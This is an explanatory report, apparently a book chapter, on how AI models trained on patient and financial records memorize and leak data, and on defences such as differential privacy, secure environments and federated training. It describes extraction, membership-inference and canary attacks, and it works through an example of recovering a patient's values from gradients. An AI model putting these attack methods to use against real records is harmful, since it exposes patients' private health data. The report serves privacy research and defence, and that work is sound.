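Someone trying to steal medical information has easier targets than de-identified notes. Tonekaboni and colleagues make this point about attacks on models, and it applies to linkage too. El Emam and colleagues cite 252 large breaches of identifiable health records, reported to HHS in about 15 months, that exposed the records of 7.8 million patients. They warn that hospitals that gave up on de-identification would send out more records with names attached.

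The more likely risk comes from a partner that already has people's names. An insurer knows its customers' birth years, sex and diagnoses, the three details used in the worked example, and it has a motive to learn more about them. El Emam and colleagues recommend contracts that forbid re-identification and hold recipients accountable, but a breach would be as hard for a hospital to detect as unauthorized training. The buyer in the invented deal never received the notes, so it could link only what it could extract from the model's weights.

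## Experiments that measure memorization of patient records

The more of the notes the model memorized, the more the buyer in the invented deal could extract about a patient. Researchers have tested for memorization using hospital notes, coded records and scans. Some extracted thousands of names and dates from a model, while others found almost no trace of any patient. The results differ partly because the researchers ran different tests on different data.

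### How to test for memorization

The simplest test looks for verbatim overlap. A tester gives the model the beginning of a training document and compares the model's continuation with the rest of the document. Testers often treat 30 identical tokens in a row (about 20 words) as a copy, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A match that long is unlikely to be an accident, but it may be only a stock phrase. The test also misses passages that the model repeats with a few words changed.

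In membership inference, the tester usually calculates the probability the model gives a record, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data. Suppose a tester scores 100 notes from the training data and 100 similar notes that the developer held back from training. If 50 notes from each group score above some threshold, a score above it doesn't help show whether a note was in the training data. If 50 training notes and only one held-back note score above it, a high score is strong evidence that a note was in the training data.

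With real notes, a tester often can't tell whether the model has memorized a sentence or the sentence is just easy to predict. A canary avoids this problem because it is a random item that a developer adds to the training data, and nothing else in the data helps to predict it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of news articles and trained a small language model on them. They then calculated the probability the model gave to that sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The inserted number had the highest probability, and the next most likely numbers were slight variations on it.

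They turned this ranking into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A number that ranks first among a billion has the maximum exposure of about 30 bits, because log₂ of a billion is about 30 and log₂ of 1 is 0. At rank 1,000, the exposure would be about 20 bits. If the model had learned nothing, the true number would typically rank in the middle of the list, for an exposure of 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list would need.

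*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, points out that the exposure score depends on how many secrets were possible. A canary with only two possible values can't score above 1 bit, so scores from different tests are not comparable. A high exposure also doesn't mean the secret will turn up in ordinary use. In the experiment with the random number, the model's most likely first digit was 0, although the secret began with 2. Someone who accepted the model's suggestions would not have seen the number, but an attacker who ranked the candidates would have found it at the top.

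Researchers developed these tests on emails and news before applying them to medicine. Carlini and colleagues inserted an invented social security number, or "canary", once into 5 megabytes of financial news. A model trained on that text completed the number when they typed its first three digits. They also extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on Enron's emails. At Google, they tested Smart Compose, which suggests sentence completions and was trained on the emails of millions of users. They measured no memorization of a canary that appeared once among a billion sequences, and 10,000 copies raised a canary's exposure, their measure of memorization, to only about 10. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* points out that a phrase such as "the accident was widely reported in the press" could identify a patient even in text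 that software had de-identified. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues tried to extract patients' identifiers from a language model trained on clinical notes. According to the summary in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), simple probes failed, but more advanced attacks might work.

### Notes with the names left in

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, which Nature Communications published in June 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) used the records of 13,000 patients admitted through Yale New Haven Health's emergency department. They fine-tuned two language models, each with about 8 billion weights, to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 of these records. They left the identifiers in to see which ones the models would reproduce.

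After fine-tuning, one of the models, the general-purpose Llama 3, put the right diagnosis first in 54.8% of test cases, up from 48.6%. It also began to reproduce text from its training records. When the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of a record, it reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row for 2.3% of the records. With the first 500 tokens, it did so for 28%.

Before fine-tuning, the same model had never processed these notes, and it scored 0% and 7% on the two tests. The 7% must come from wording that is predictable or recurs within a note, so the 28% overstates memorization. The comparison also doesn't separate memorization of particular patients' stories from learning the hospital's standard phrases, because fine-tuning teaches both. To separate them, the researchers would have had to test the fine-tuned model on Yale notes it had not trained on.

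Li and colleagues then used detection software to find identifiers in 10,000 of the fine-tuned model's outputs, and checked each hit by hand against the patient's original record. They confirmed 3,192 items: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. They counted more kinds of information than Safe Harbor covers, including the names of doctors and hospitals, and most of the ages they counted could stay in a record under Safe Harbor. Some matches may be lucky guesses, because a model that has read the start of a note can often guess a patient's age, and the researchers report this count only for the fine-tuned model, with no other model for comparison. But they did not try targeted attacks, which might extract more names.

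The researchers also read 200 outputs, picked at random from those that clearly overlapped with the source record, and found 98 sensitive details that are not standard identifiers. Nineteen concerned a history of substance or alcohol abuse, 34 concerned the family (mostly which relative had described the patient's medical history), 36 were laboratory findings or medications, and nine were about hospitals or doctors. The total counts details rather than patients, and the rate doesn't apply to all outputs because the researchers chose only ones that overlapped with the records. The detection software had also missed 30 identifiers in the same outputs. Twenty-three of those were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor doesn't list.

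In this experiment, the medical model memorized records before it was overtrained, which developers often assume does not happen. Copying rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy improved until the seventh. Between the seventh and tenth passes, accuracy fell and the share of records that the model copied from rose from 7.5% to 11.6%. Stopping at the seventh pass would therefore have avoided some of the copying, but much of it had already happened.

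Copying isn't always harmful. Li and colleagues reviewed 400 passages that another medical model had copied from the clinical guidelines in its training data, and 192 were the same website disclaimer. They also compared the model before and after fine-tuning it on medical exam questions. With long prompts, 87% of the guideline passages that either version copied were copied by both. For abstracts of medical papers, the overlap was 50–76%. If clinical notes behave like guidelines, the insurance software company in the invented deal would not have erased the hospital's notes by fine-tuning the model for its own product.

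### Coded records

Many hospital models learn from codes instead of notes. Each patient's record becomes a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and the time between them, with no names. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model of this kind trained on the MIMIC-IV hospital records.

The first experiment tested how closely the model could reconstruct a patient's record. For 3,000 patients from the training data, the researchers prompted the model with nothing, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record, then compared the next 100 codes it generated with the real ones. Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the closest were short runs of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, which reveal almost nothing about a patient.

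The next test targeted stigmatized conditions, such as HIV, substance abuse and schizophrenia. The researchers removed any code directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them. When the prompt contained only the patient's age, they flagged nobody. When it contained 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental illness, and 72% of those flags were correct, although only about 6% of patients had such a diagnosis. The test missed almost nine in ten of the patients with a mental illness diagnosis.

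In another test, the researchers trained a classifier to identify sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it converts records into. The classifier did little better than chance. A membership inference test on 10,000 records also failed to reliably distinguish patients in the training data from others, even when the researchers supplied 1,024 tokens of a patient's history.

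The flagged patients show how hard it is to tell recall from sound clinical inference. One prompt contained a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations. A doctor might well have suspected HIV too. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who went to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted this as a failure because the prompt held no clear sign of drinking, though repeated falls at 48 are arguably a reason to ask about alcohol.

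To sort such cases, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If a prediction disappears when the age changes from 48 to 50, the model had probably memorized one person's record, and if it holds for people of similar age, the model has probably learned a pattern. The predictions held in the two examples they present, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse. The method does detect strong memorization. In a toy model with a planted memorized sequence, changing the sequence's first digit cut the telltale output from 100% of continuations to about 2.5%. But age was the only personal detail that EHRMamba2 took as input, and changing it leaves the codes in the record intact. A model that identified a patient from an unusual series of codes could therefore pass this test.

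In the last test, the researchers examined patients who might be easier to single out. Prompts with an age and a diagnosis that occurred only once in the training data raised concern in two cases, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode. Those diagnoses are close to the sensitive conditions the researchers were testing for, so the model may only have been linking related codes. The researchers found no memorized records among patients aged 85 and over.

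### A coin flip for every patient

A more direct way to separate recall from inference is to run the same prompts on patients the model has never processed. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues did this in November 2026 in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. Their model was trained on the coded MIMIC-IV records of 228,508 patients and had about 50 million weights, which is small for a modern model.

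Like Tonekaboni and colleagues, they found that the model reconstructed records better from longer prompts, including for new patients. Its accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher on training patients than on new ones, so nearly all of the improvement came from clinical patterns rather than memorization.

Stibbe and colleagues also tried to make the model reveal diagnoses of depression. They took 300 training patients and 300 new patients with the diagnosis, and gave the model just enough of each record to match no other patient in the training data. At the best point in its training, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the new ones. It also did so in 11–12% of continuations for similar patients who had never had the diagnosis, so an attacker who believed it would often be wrong. The similar rates for training and new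 patients don't rule out memorization, as Stibbe and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts were short, and in about a third of the patients with depression the diagnosis first appears more than 1,000 tokens into the record, where the model might never have reached it.

The canary test was more sensitive. For a second model, the researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Medical knowledge cannot help predict a random label, so a model that recovers training patients' labels better than chance has memorized something about those individual patients. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the probability that, given one patient labeled A and one labeled B, the model rates A as more likely for the patient who has it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recovery scores 1.

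The large model scored 0.549 on training patients and 0.500 on new ones. To check that the test could detect strong memorization, Stibbe and colleagues overfitted another model on only 1,000 patients, and it scored 1.000 on those patients and 0.500 on everyone else. The large model had therefore memorized only a very small amount. It put more than 55% probability on the correct label for 30,529 patients and on the wrong label for 22,311.

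An average like 0.549 can hide patients at serious risk. Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 patients, guesses blindly about 900 of them and is always right about the other 100. The attacker's overall success rate is only 55%, but those 100 patients have no protection. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues measured this risk for each patient. They attacked models trained on seven types of medical data, including 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays. According to Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, standard evaluations can overlook serious risks to individual patients, particularly those from underrepresented groups.

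Stibbe and colleagues looked for such patients and found that their model gave more than 75% probability to the correct label for only one training patient, and to the wrong label for one other. So the weak signal was spread thinly across many people, at least for these labels. The labels don't show whether anyone could extract a diagnosis. The researchers also used a different model for the depression test, although the two models performed almost equally well on clinical predictions.

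### Scans

Some researchers hope to publish artificial scans in place of real ones, so that others can study them without seeing any patient's data. The generators are often diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2026), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained such models on knee and brain MRI, CT images of heart arteries, and X-rays.

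Each model generated as many images as it had trained on, and a second model checked these for copies, including flipped and rotated ones. An image counted as a copy if it was closer to a training image than 95% of training images were to their nearest match among real scans held back from training. On average, 68.7% of the generated images were copies, and the models reproduced 37.2% of their training images.

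The detector flagged 32.6% of the training images as memorized, but it also flagged 5.9% of 10,000 X-rays that the generator had not trained on. Two experts then judged 50 of the detected X-ray copies. Each rejected six and classified most of the rest as copies with small differences, such as a missing vessel. Even after allowing for these errors, the models had memorized a large share of the scans.

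The Yale researchers had typed the start of a record, but these generators produced near-copies without being given any information about a patient. A hospital that published 10,000 artificial X-rays from such a model would be publishing thousands of near-copies of its patients' real X-rays.

### Why the results differ

Dataset size is one reason. Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 records, and Dar and colleagues on between 242 and 10,000 scans, while Stibbe and colleagues had data from more than 200,000 patients. Dar and colleagues also tested the effect of size by training on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 X-rays, with the same number of passes through each set. The share of X-rays the model memorized fell from about 54% to under 18%, but the number memorized rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. The larger dataset therefore lowered each patient's risk but not the number of patients affected.

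Model size has the opposite effect, because larger models generally memorized more in both Li's and Dar's experiments, and the Yale models had more than 150 times as many weights as the one Stibbe and colleagues trained. A commercial developer would probably fine-tune a model at least as large as Yale's.

Models also memorize text more readily when it is repeated. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, with a translation model, a canary that appeared once became 1,000 times more likely than chance, and one that appeared four times was completely memorized. Hospital notes are repetitive because a doctor may copy yesterday's note and change a line, so a patient who stays two weeks can have fourteen nearly identical notes. Developers usually remove exact duplicates before training, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that standard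 methods leave near-duplicates in place, and that a near-duplicate can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

Free text also gives a model more to memorize than codes do. Stibbe and colleagues' model used a vocabulary of 4,509 codes, and a typical sequence of routine tests looks much the same for thousands of patients. But a note can contain a sentence that no other doctor has written. The Yale model could reveal names, which a model of codes doesn't have, because the researchers had left them in.

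None of these experiments varied dataset size, repetition and data type together, so how much each contributes is unknown. The invented hospital's large dataset of a hundred million notes is reassuring, but the fact that they are free text is a concern. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which general language models reproduced about 0.1% of tested passages exactly. The same proportion of the hospital's notes would be 100,000.

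### What removing identifiers prevents

A model cannot leak a name that is not in its training data. If the Yale researchers had de-identified their records first, they would have removed most of the 901 names and the full dates, and a model that then produced a name would probably have made it up. This protection is the main reason for a hospital to de-identify notes even when a model will never leave its building.

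Removing names from patient notes does not stop a model from memorizing and reproducing the rest of the text. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model built by continuing to pretrain a general model on de-identified MIMIC notes. Given a 50-token prompt, Me-LLaMA reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row for 15.3% of the notes they tried, compared with 0.1% for the general model. Some of the reproduced text is probably the hospital's standard wording.

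Removing identifiers doesn't stop membership inference, since the attacker already knows whose record it is. It also doesn't stop a model from predicting HIV from a CD8 count, whether or not the patient was in the training data. A person whose insurer guesses her diagnosis correctly is no better off if the model learned the pattern from other people's records. Differential privacy can limit what a model retains about her own record, but it wouldn't prevent a good guess. It was the only method that eliminated memorization in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, though it made the models somewhat less accurate.

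### How much an attacker needs to know

In their August 2026 paper on patient privacy, Tonekaboni and colleagues propose judging a leak by what information someone needs beforehand and what the model reveals. The information needed ranges from nothing about any particular patient to details such as a medication list or a scan. The information revealed ranges from details that could be linked to a patient with outside help to details that identify the patient directly.

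The experiments differ more on these axes than their percentages suggest. An attacker would need no information about any patient to get scans from Dar and colleagues' generators, but the scans came without names. The Yale model could reveal a name, but only to an attacker who had the opening lines of that patient's note, which few outsiders would have. To learn the random label in Stibbe and colleagues' test, an attacker would need the patient's record up to that point, and the label has no clinical value.

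Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend broader testing and stronger access controls for leaks that need no patient-specific information, because anyone with access to the model could cause one. The beekeeper's note in the invented deal leaked this way, to a doctor who had named only a disorder. But it can be hard to decide what counts as patient-specific. In one of their own scenarios, they classify a prompt that gives a woman's approximate age, hospital, month of visit and symptoms as containing no patient-specific information. A neighbor who knew those four things would probably think of one particular woman.

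The framework also has no axis for how often leaks happen. A model that reveals one note in ten million prompts and a generator that copies half its training scans could have the same position, so a developer would still need to measure how often each one leaks before deciding whether to release it.

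## What differential privacy and secure environments can guarantee

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one person's record, including attacks invented after the model is sold. The developer adds randomness during training to get this protection, which usually makes the model less accurate. Memorization tests can't give the same guarantee, because they find only the leaks that a tester looks for, and a model that resists every known attack may be vulnerable to a later one.

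### The definition

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for a single record. A randomized procedure M, such as a way of training a model, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

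When δ is zero, differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability that training produces any given model, and epsilon (ε) sets the limit. At ε = 1, the probabilities with and without the record can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of up to about 2,981.

Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* shows how randomness can protect people in a survey about illegal drug use. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and let the second coin choose the answer. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so a yes doesn't prove that someone uses drugs. The ratio of these rates is three, so ε, its natural logarithm, is about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate by subtracting the expected number of random yeses. If 400 of 1,000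 people say yes, about 250 of those answers are random, which leaves 150 yeses among about 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the `Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, expressed the guarantee as a limit on what an observer can infer, whatever else the observer knows. Suppose a neighbor thinks there is a 1% chance that the beekeeper's record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. If δ is zero, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, they can rise to at most 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. The limit is about 17% at ε = 3, 80% at ε = 6 and 97% at ε = 8.

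These are upper bounds, and a real attacker may fall far short of them. But a developer that advertises "differential privacy" at ε = 8 guarantees very little protection in the worst case.

Delta (δ) allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the usual advice to keep it no larger than one divided by the number of records, but even that limit can be too high. A program that picked one of a million patients at random and published her whole record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000,000.

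### Private training

In ordinary training, software calculates how each record in a batch would change the weights, a list of numbers called a gradient, and averages the results. The usual private method, DP-SGD, adds some steps:

1. It calculates the gradient for each record separately.
2. It clips any gradient that exceeds a set size, scaling it down to that size. An unusual note like the beekeeper's might otherwise change the weights far more than a routine one.
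3. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise, large enough to hide the most that any one record could have contributed.
4. It updates the weights and adds the privacy spent in that step to a running total. Training stops when the total reaches the agreed budget.

Total privacy loss grows more slowly than the number of training steps. By Mohammadi and colleagues' approximation, the loss over 10,000 steps is about 100 times the loss from one step.

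Once training ends, nothing anyone does with the weights alone can weaken the differential privacy guarantee. It holds no matter how many times customers prompt the model. It also holds if a buyer fine-tunes the model on other data, even if the buyer never signed the hospital's contract. But the privacy budget grows if the hospital lets a second developer train on the same notes. If each developer uses ε = 3, the guarantee against someone with both models is ε = 6.

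### Protecting the patient instead of the note

Differential privacy is defined in terms of a change to one record, so the guarantee depends on what the developer counts as a record. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *event-level privacy* using datasets that differ in a single event, such as one transaction or one row. For a hospital, that could mean one note.

Suppose a developer protects each note at ε = 1, and a patient who stayed for two weeks has 14 notes. Removing her from the data means removing all 14. Each note can multiply the odds by up to 2.7, so together they can multiply them by up to 1.2 million, which would raise the neighbor's estimate from 1% to 99.99%.

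*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, warns that protecting single examples may not stop a model from memorizing details that recur across one user's messages, such as a bank account number. It recommends protecting at least all of a user's data as one unit wherever possible. This is harder for emails and chats, which may involve several people. The beekeeper's note has the same problem, because it also contains her sister's phone number.

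To protect whole patients, the developer can clip the combined influence of all of a patient's notes. The hospital must then attach a code for each patient, which HIPAA allows, so that the developer can group the notes. Someone with a hundred notes then has no more influence on the model than someone with one, even though patients with long histories are often the most important for training a clinical model.

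For business records, the right unit to protect may be a company. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) describes a benchmark based on real audits that protects each audit binder as a unit. The researchers agreed on a privacy limit with auditors before opening any binders. They released only noisy statistics, such as the distribution of six financial ratios, and generated artificial records from those. A client with several binders would have weaker protection than the stated limit.

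### What it costs in accuracy

The table shows results from medicine, finance and general text. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1 for both F1 and AUROC.

| Task | Without privacy | Looser budget | Stricter budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (AUROC) | 0.897 | 0.874 at ε = 7.9 | 0.840 at ε = 0.5 | Mohammadi and colleagues |
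| Abdominal CT (AUROC) | 0.997 | 0.993 at ε = 8 | 0.920 at ε = 0.5 | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Skin images (accuracy) | 69% | 61% at ε = 10 | 43% at ε = 3 | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Coding discharge summaries (F1) | 0.52 | 0.33 at ε = 6 | 0.26 at ε = 2 | Imperial College study described below |
| Detecting payment fraud (F1) | 0.920 | 0.879 at ε = 10 | 0.791 at ε = 1 | NVIDIA and bank study described below |
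| Sorting news stories (accuracy) | 90% | 77% at ε = 8 | 75% at ε = 3 | Fine-tuning study described below |

Differential privacy generally works best on scans. Mohammadi and colleagues found that imaging models often stay close to their normal accuracy at around ε = 10, especially if they start from a pretrained model, while ε = 1 often reduces accuracy substantially. Small datasets lose more accuracy because the same noise is spread over fewer records, so the invented hospital has an advantage with its million patients.

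Hospital text is harder to train on with differential privacy. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) used 44,778 discharge summaries to train billion-weight models to assign diagnostic codes. Their best method at ε = 6 first trained two larger private models, then used them to write and label artificial notes for training the small one. The small model recovered 63% of the performance of a model trained without differential privacy, and training took 38–49 hours instead of three.

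Dufour and Duncan also ran membership inference attacks. The attacks scored about 0.5 against the private models, the same as guessing, even though ε = 6 would in theory allow an attacker to do very well. But they scored only 0.565 against the ordinary model, so the private models lost more than a third of its performance to stop an attack that barely worked. The best argument for accepting that loss is that the study tested one family of attacks and reported averages, which can hide individual patients at serious risk. A hospital would have to weigh the lost performance against the risk from untested attacks.

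In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), who work at NVIDIA, three banks and a security company, used synthetic payments with fraud added by fixed rules. Real fraudsters adapt, so real losses could differ. Roth and colleagues note that for a bank with many transactions, even a drop of 0.04 in F1 measurably affects how much fraud it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

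The last row of the table comes from *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which fine-tuned a small Llama model. Loosening the privacy budget from ε = 3 to ε = 8 recovered less than two of the 15 percentage points of accuracy lost, so a developer can't expect to regain the rest by asking the hospital for a slightly larger ε.

Dufour and Duncan's privacy guarantee covers a single discharge summary, and Roth and colleagues' covers a single payment. Protecting all of a patient's or bank customer's records would probably reduce model accuracy more.

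### VaultGemma, and private models that make things up

Private fine-tuning protects only the records used for fine-tuning. A general model may already have memorized personal details from its pretraining data, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. Google therefore trained a language model with differential privacy from the start. The model, described in *VaultGemma* (2025), has a billion weights and was trained on 13 trillion tokens with ε ≤ 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion.

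The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 700 words. It does not cover a person or even a document, because one document can be split across several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. This choice is understandable for web text, where nobody has a list of who wrote what, but it would be a poor one for patients' notes.

The Google team prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no memorization, while every comparable model trained without differential privacy showed some. But VaultGemma answered only 11% of questions on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. The team says VaultGemma is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

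Training with differential privacy can also lead a model to make more false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, software judged 37.7% of claims correct when the model was fine-tuned without differential privacy and 31.6% when it was fine-tuned at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so private training had taught it essentially nothing about those topics, and it filled the gaps with false statements. The loss was smaller on science topics, which the model partly knew before fine-tuning. There, 56.1% of claims were correct without differential privacy and 53.5% with it.

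They also found that a fact had to appear several times before a private model learned it. In a hospital, that would affect rare diseases most. The method that keeps the beekeeper's note out of the model could also leave the model with false information about her disorder, unless other patients' notes or the pretraining data covered the disorder.

### What a contract could require, and what it would miss

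A data use agreement could make the guarantee a condition:

> Developer shall train every Derived Model with differential privacy that protects each patient's records as a whole. The total privacy loss across all training runs on the Data, including runs whose models Developer discards, shall not exceed ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Developer shall give Hospital the code, settings and logs needed to check this.

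The clause includes discarded models because the developer uses them to choose the one it keeps. The hospital needs the logs because it cannot tell from the weights how much noise the developer added. A canary test could expose a serious mistake but could not prove that the total privacy loss stayed below 3. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), the final guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can help hospitals judge such claims.

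A developer that followed this clause perfectly could still cause most of the harm in the invented deal. Differential privacy does not stop a thief from copying the notes on the developer's servers, and it does not hide facts about groups. In slides introducing the guide, Near and colleagues define a privacy-preserving analysis partly as one that learns useful information about the population. If thousands of records show that patients who speak little English wait longer for a specialist, the model can learn this, because removing any one patient hardly changes the pattern.

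The noise may make such patients worse off. A small group contributes few records, so noise can obscure more of what the model would have learned about them. Mohammadi and colleagues found only five studies that examined this, and several reported that differential privacy can widen the gaps between groups.

Differential privacy also does not restrict what people use the model for. The company that turned the model into an insurance product could have done the same with a differentially private version, while truthfully telling customers that it protected each patient's record.

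### Letting a model out of a secure environment

A hospital can also keep its notes inside a secure data environment and make the developer train there. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from the British research project GRAIMATTER, describes how these environments usually work. Staff approve projects and train the researchers, who see only the pseudonymized data they need and have no internet access or way to copy anything out. Staff also check that graphs and tables do not identify anyone before releasing them.

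A person can see when a table cell describes a single patient, but DARE UK reports that nobody can tell by looking whether a trained model discloses personal data, so it recommends testing the model. The environment should withhold some records from the researchers so that staff can compare the model's behavior on those records with its behavior on the training data. The Yale memorization experiment lacked this comparison. Models with many weights, like neural networks, should have further protection, such as training on aggregated data or with differential privacy. The environment should also store a copy of the software that produced the model so that an auditor can reproduce it.

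*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for this work. One part warns researchers about risky settings before they train a model. For example, a decision tree uses a series of questions to sort patients into groups. By default, a group may contain a single patient, whose outcome then becomes the model's prediction for that group. The environment's staff can set a larger minimum group size.

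The other part consists of attacks on the finished model. One test hides a value in a patient's record and checks whether the model helps an attacker fill it in more often for patients whose records were used in training than for other patients. Smith and colleagues also simulate attackers who know far more than a real attacker would, because a secure environment cannot control which attacks people invent after the model is released.

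The attacks they describe test whether an attacker can tell which records were used in training or infer hidden values. A hospital releasing a language model would also need to check whether the model reproduces notes, as the Yale researchers did. Passing any set of simulated attacks is weaker evidence than a differential privacy guarantee, which does not depend on the attack.

Secure environments apply different rules to releasing trained models. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) requires researchers to document a model's purpose and training. Checkers then use SACRO-ML's results to decide whether to release the model, ask for changes or refuse. UK LLC, which links data from long-running British population studies, does not let any model leave its environment. It last changed this policy in May 2026 and says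 it is keeping the policy under review.

*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework between those positions. It sorts projects by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be, so low-risk models need fewer checks. Each of its 28 recommendations names who is responsible, from the researcher to the environment's operator. But staff need the skills to carry them out, and *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls checking models "very much a specialist activity".

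### Federated training

Several institutions can use federated training to train one model without pooling their records. Each receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights. A central server averages the changes and sends out the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

Roth and colleagues simulated five banks that each encountered different types of fraud. Models trained at one bank alone averaged an F1 of 0.643. The federated model scored 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on the pooled data. It also detected types of fraud missing from a bank's own records. These results are a strong reason for banks to cooperate, although the experiment assumed that every bank was honest and held the same amount of data.

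Keeping records on site does not keep everything in them private, because model updates are calculated from the records. A simple model might predict a risk by multiplying a patient's age and glucose by two weights and adding a constant. Suppose a hospital trains it on the beekeeper alone, who is 34 with a glucose of 38, and the prediction is too high by 0.5. The gradient for each weight is the error times the patient's value, which is 17 for age and 19 for glucose. The gradient for the constant is the error itself, 0.5. Anyone who receives these three gradients can divide 17 and 19 by 0.5 to recover the beekeeper's age and glucose.

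Averaging over many patients makes reconstructing their data much harder, but researchers have built attacks that work on more complicated updates. *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025) tested how well noise stops two attacks that rebuild training text. With film reviews, noise could block reconstruction while the model stayed accurate. With two collections of single sentences, the attacks recovered more text when the model was more accurate. *DPxFin* (2026) adds noise to updates from financial institutions according to each one's reputation, and reports that this resisted an attack designed to recover rows from tables.

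In federated training, every hospital must trust the server with its raw updates if the server adds the noise, but a hospital that adds its own noise is protected from the server as well. Without enough noise, the finished model may still have memorized records, so DARE UK recommends testing federated models like any others. Each participant also ends up with a full copy of the weights, so federated training alone does not prevent the model from being sold later.

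### Exporting findings instead of weights

The strictest option is to let researchers build a model in the secure environment, test its safety there, and take out only what they learned from it. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), in which the British campaign group medConfidential criticises the Foresight project and others, argues for this. Other scientists can read, compare and challenge a finding such as "this drug helps these patients most", but they cannot do that with an exported model, which medConfidential calls a "multi-gigabyte blob which may include patient data".

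This works well when a project aims to discover something, but not when the model is the product. A doctor cannot use a published finding to draft a discharge note, and a kidney-injury alarm has to run on the patient's own readings. DARE UK argues for release because the benefit of a model lies in its predictions about new patients, so it has to leave the environment to be useful. Smith and colleagues add that if models cannot leave, other scientists cannot reproduce the results. Testing a model only where it was built also cannot show whether it works at a hospital with different patients.

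A secure environment can instead host the model and let outsiders query it. DARE UK recommends considering limits on the number of queries, with an outside party testing those limits and a contract setting out who is responsible for them. Had the invented hospital hosted its model this way, the developer would have had no weights to sell, and the hospital could have refused the insurance company access. But the hospital would have had to run a service that two hundred other hospitals relied on day and night, and those hospitals would have had to send it their own patients' details.

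## Experiments on how private data shapes a model's behavior

Differential privacy and secure environments limit what a model reveals about the people in its training data, but not how it treats everyone else, such as the patients who speak little English and whose referrals the hypothetical model delays. Researchers have found several ways that training data can produce behavior like this, though mostly using artificial datasets rather than hospital or bank records.

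### A risk score that learned to predict spending

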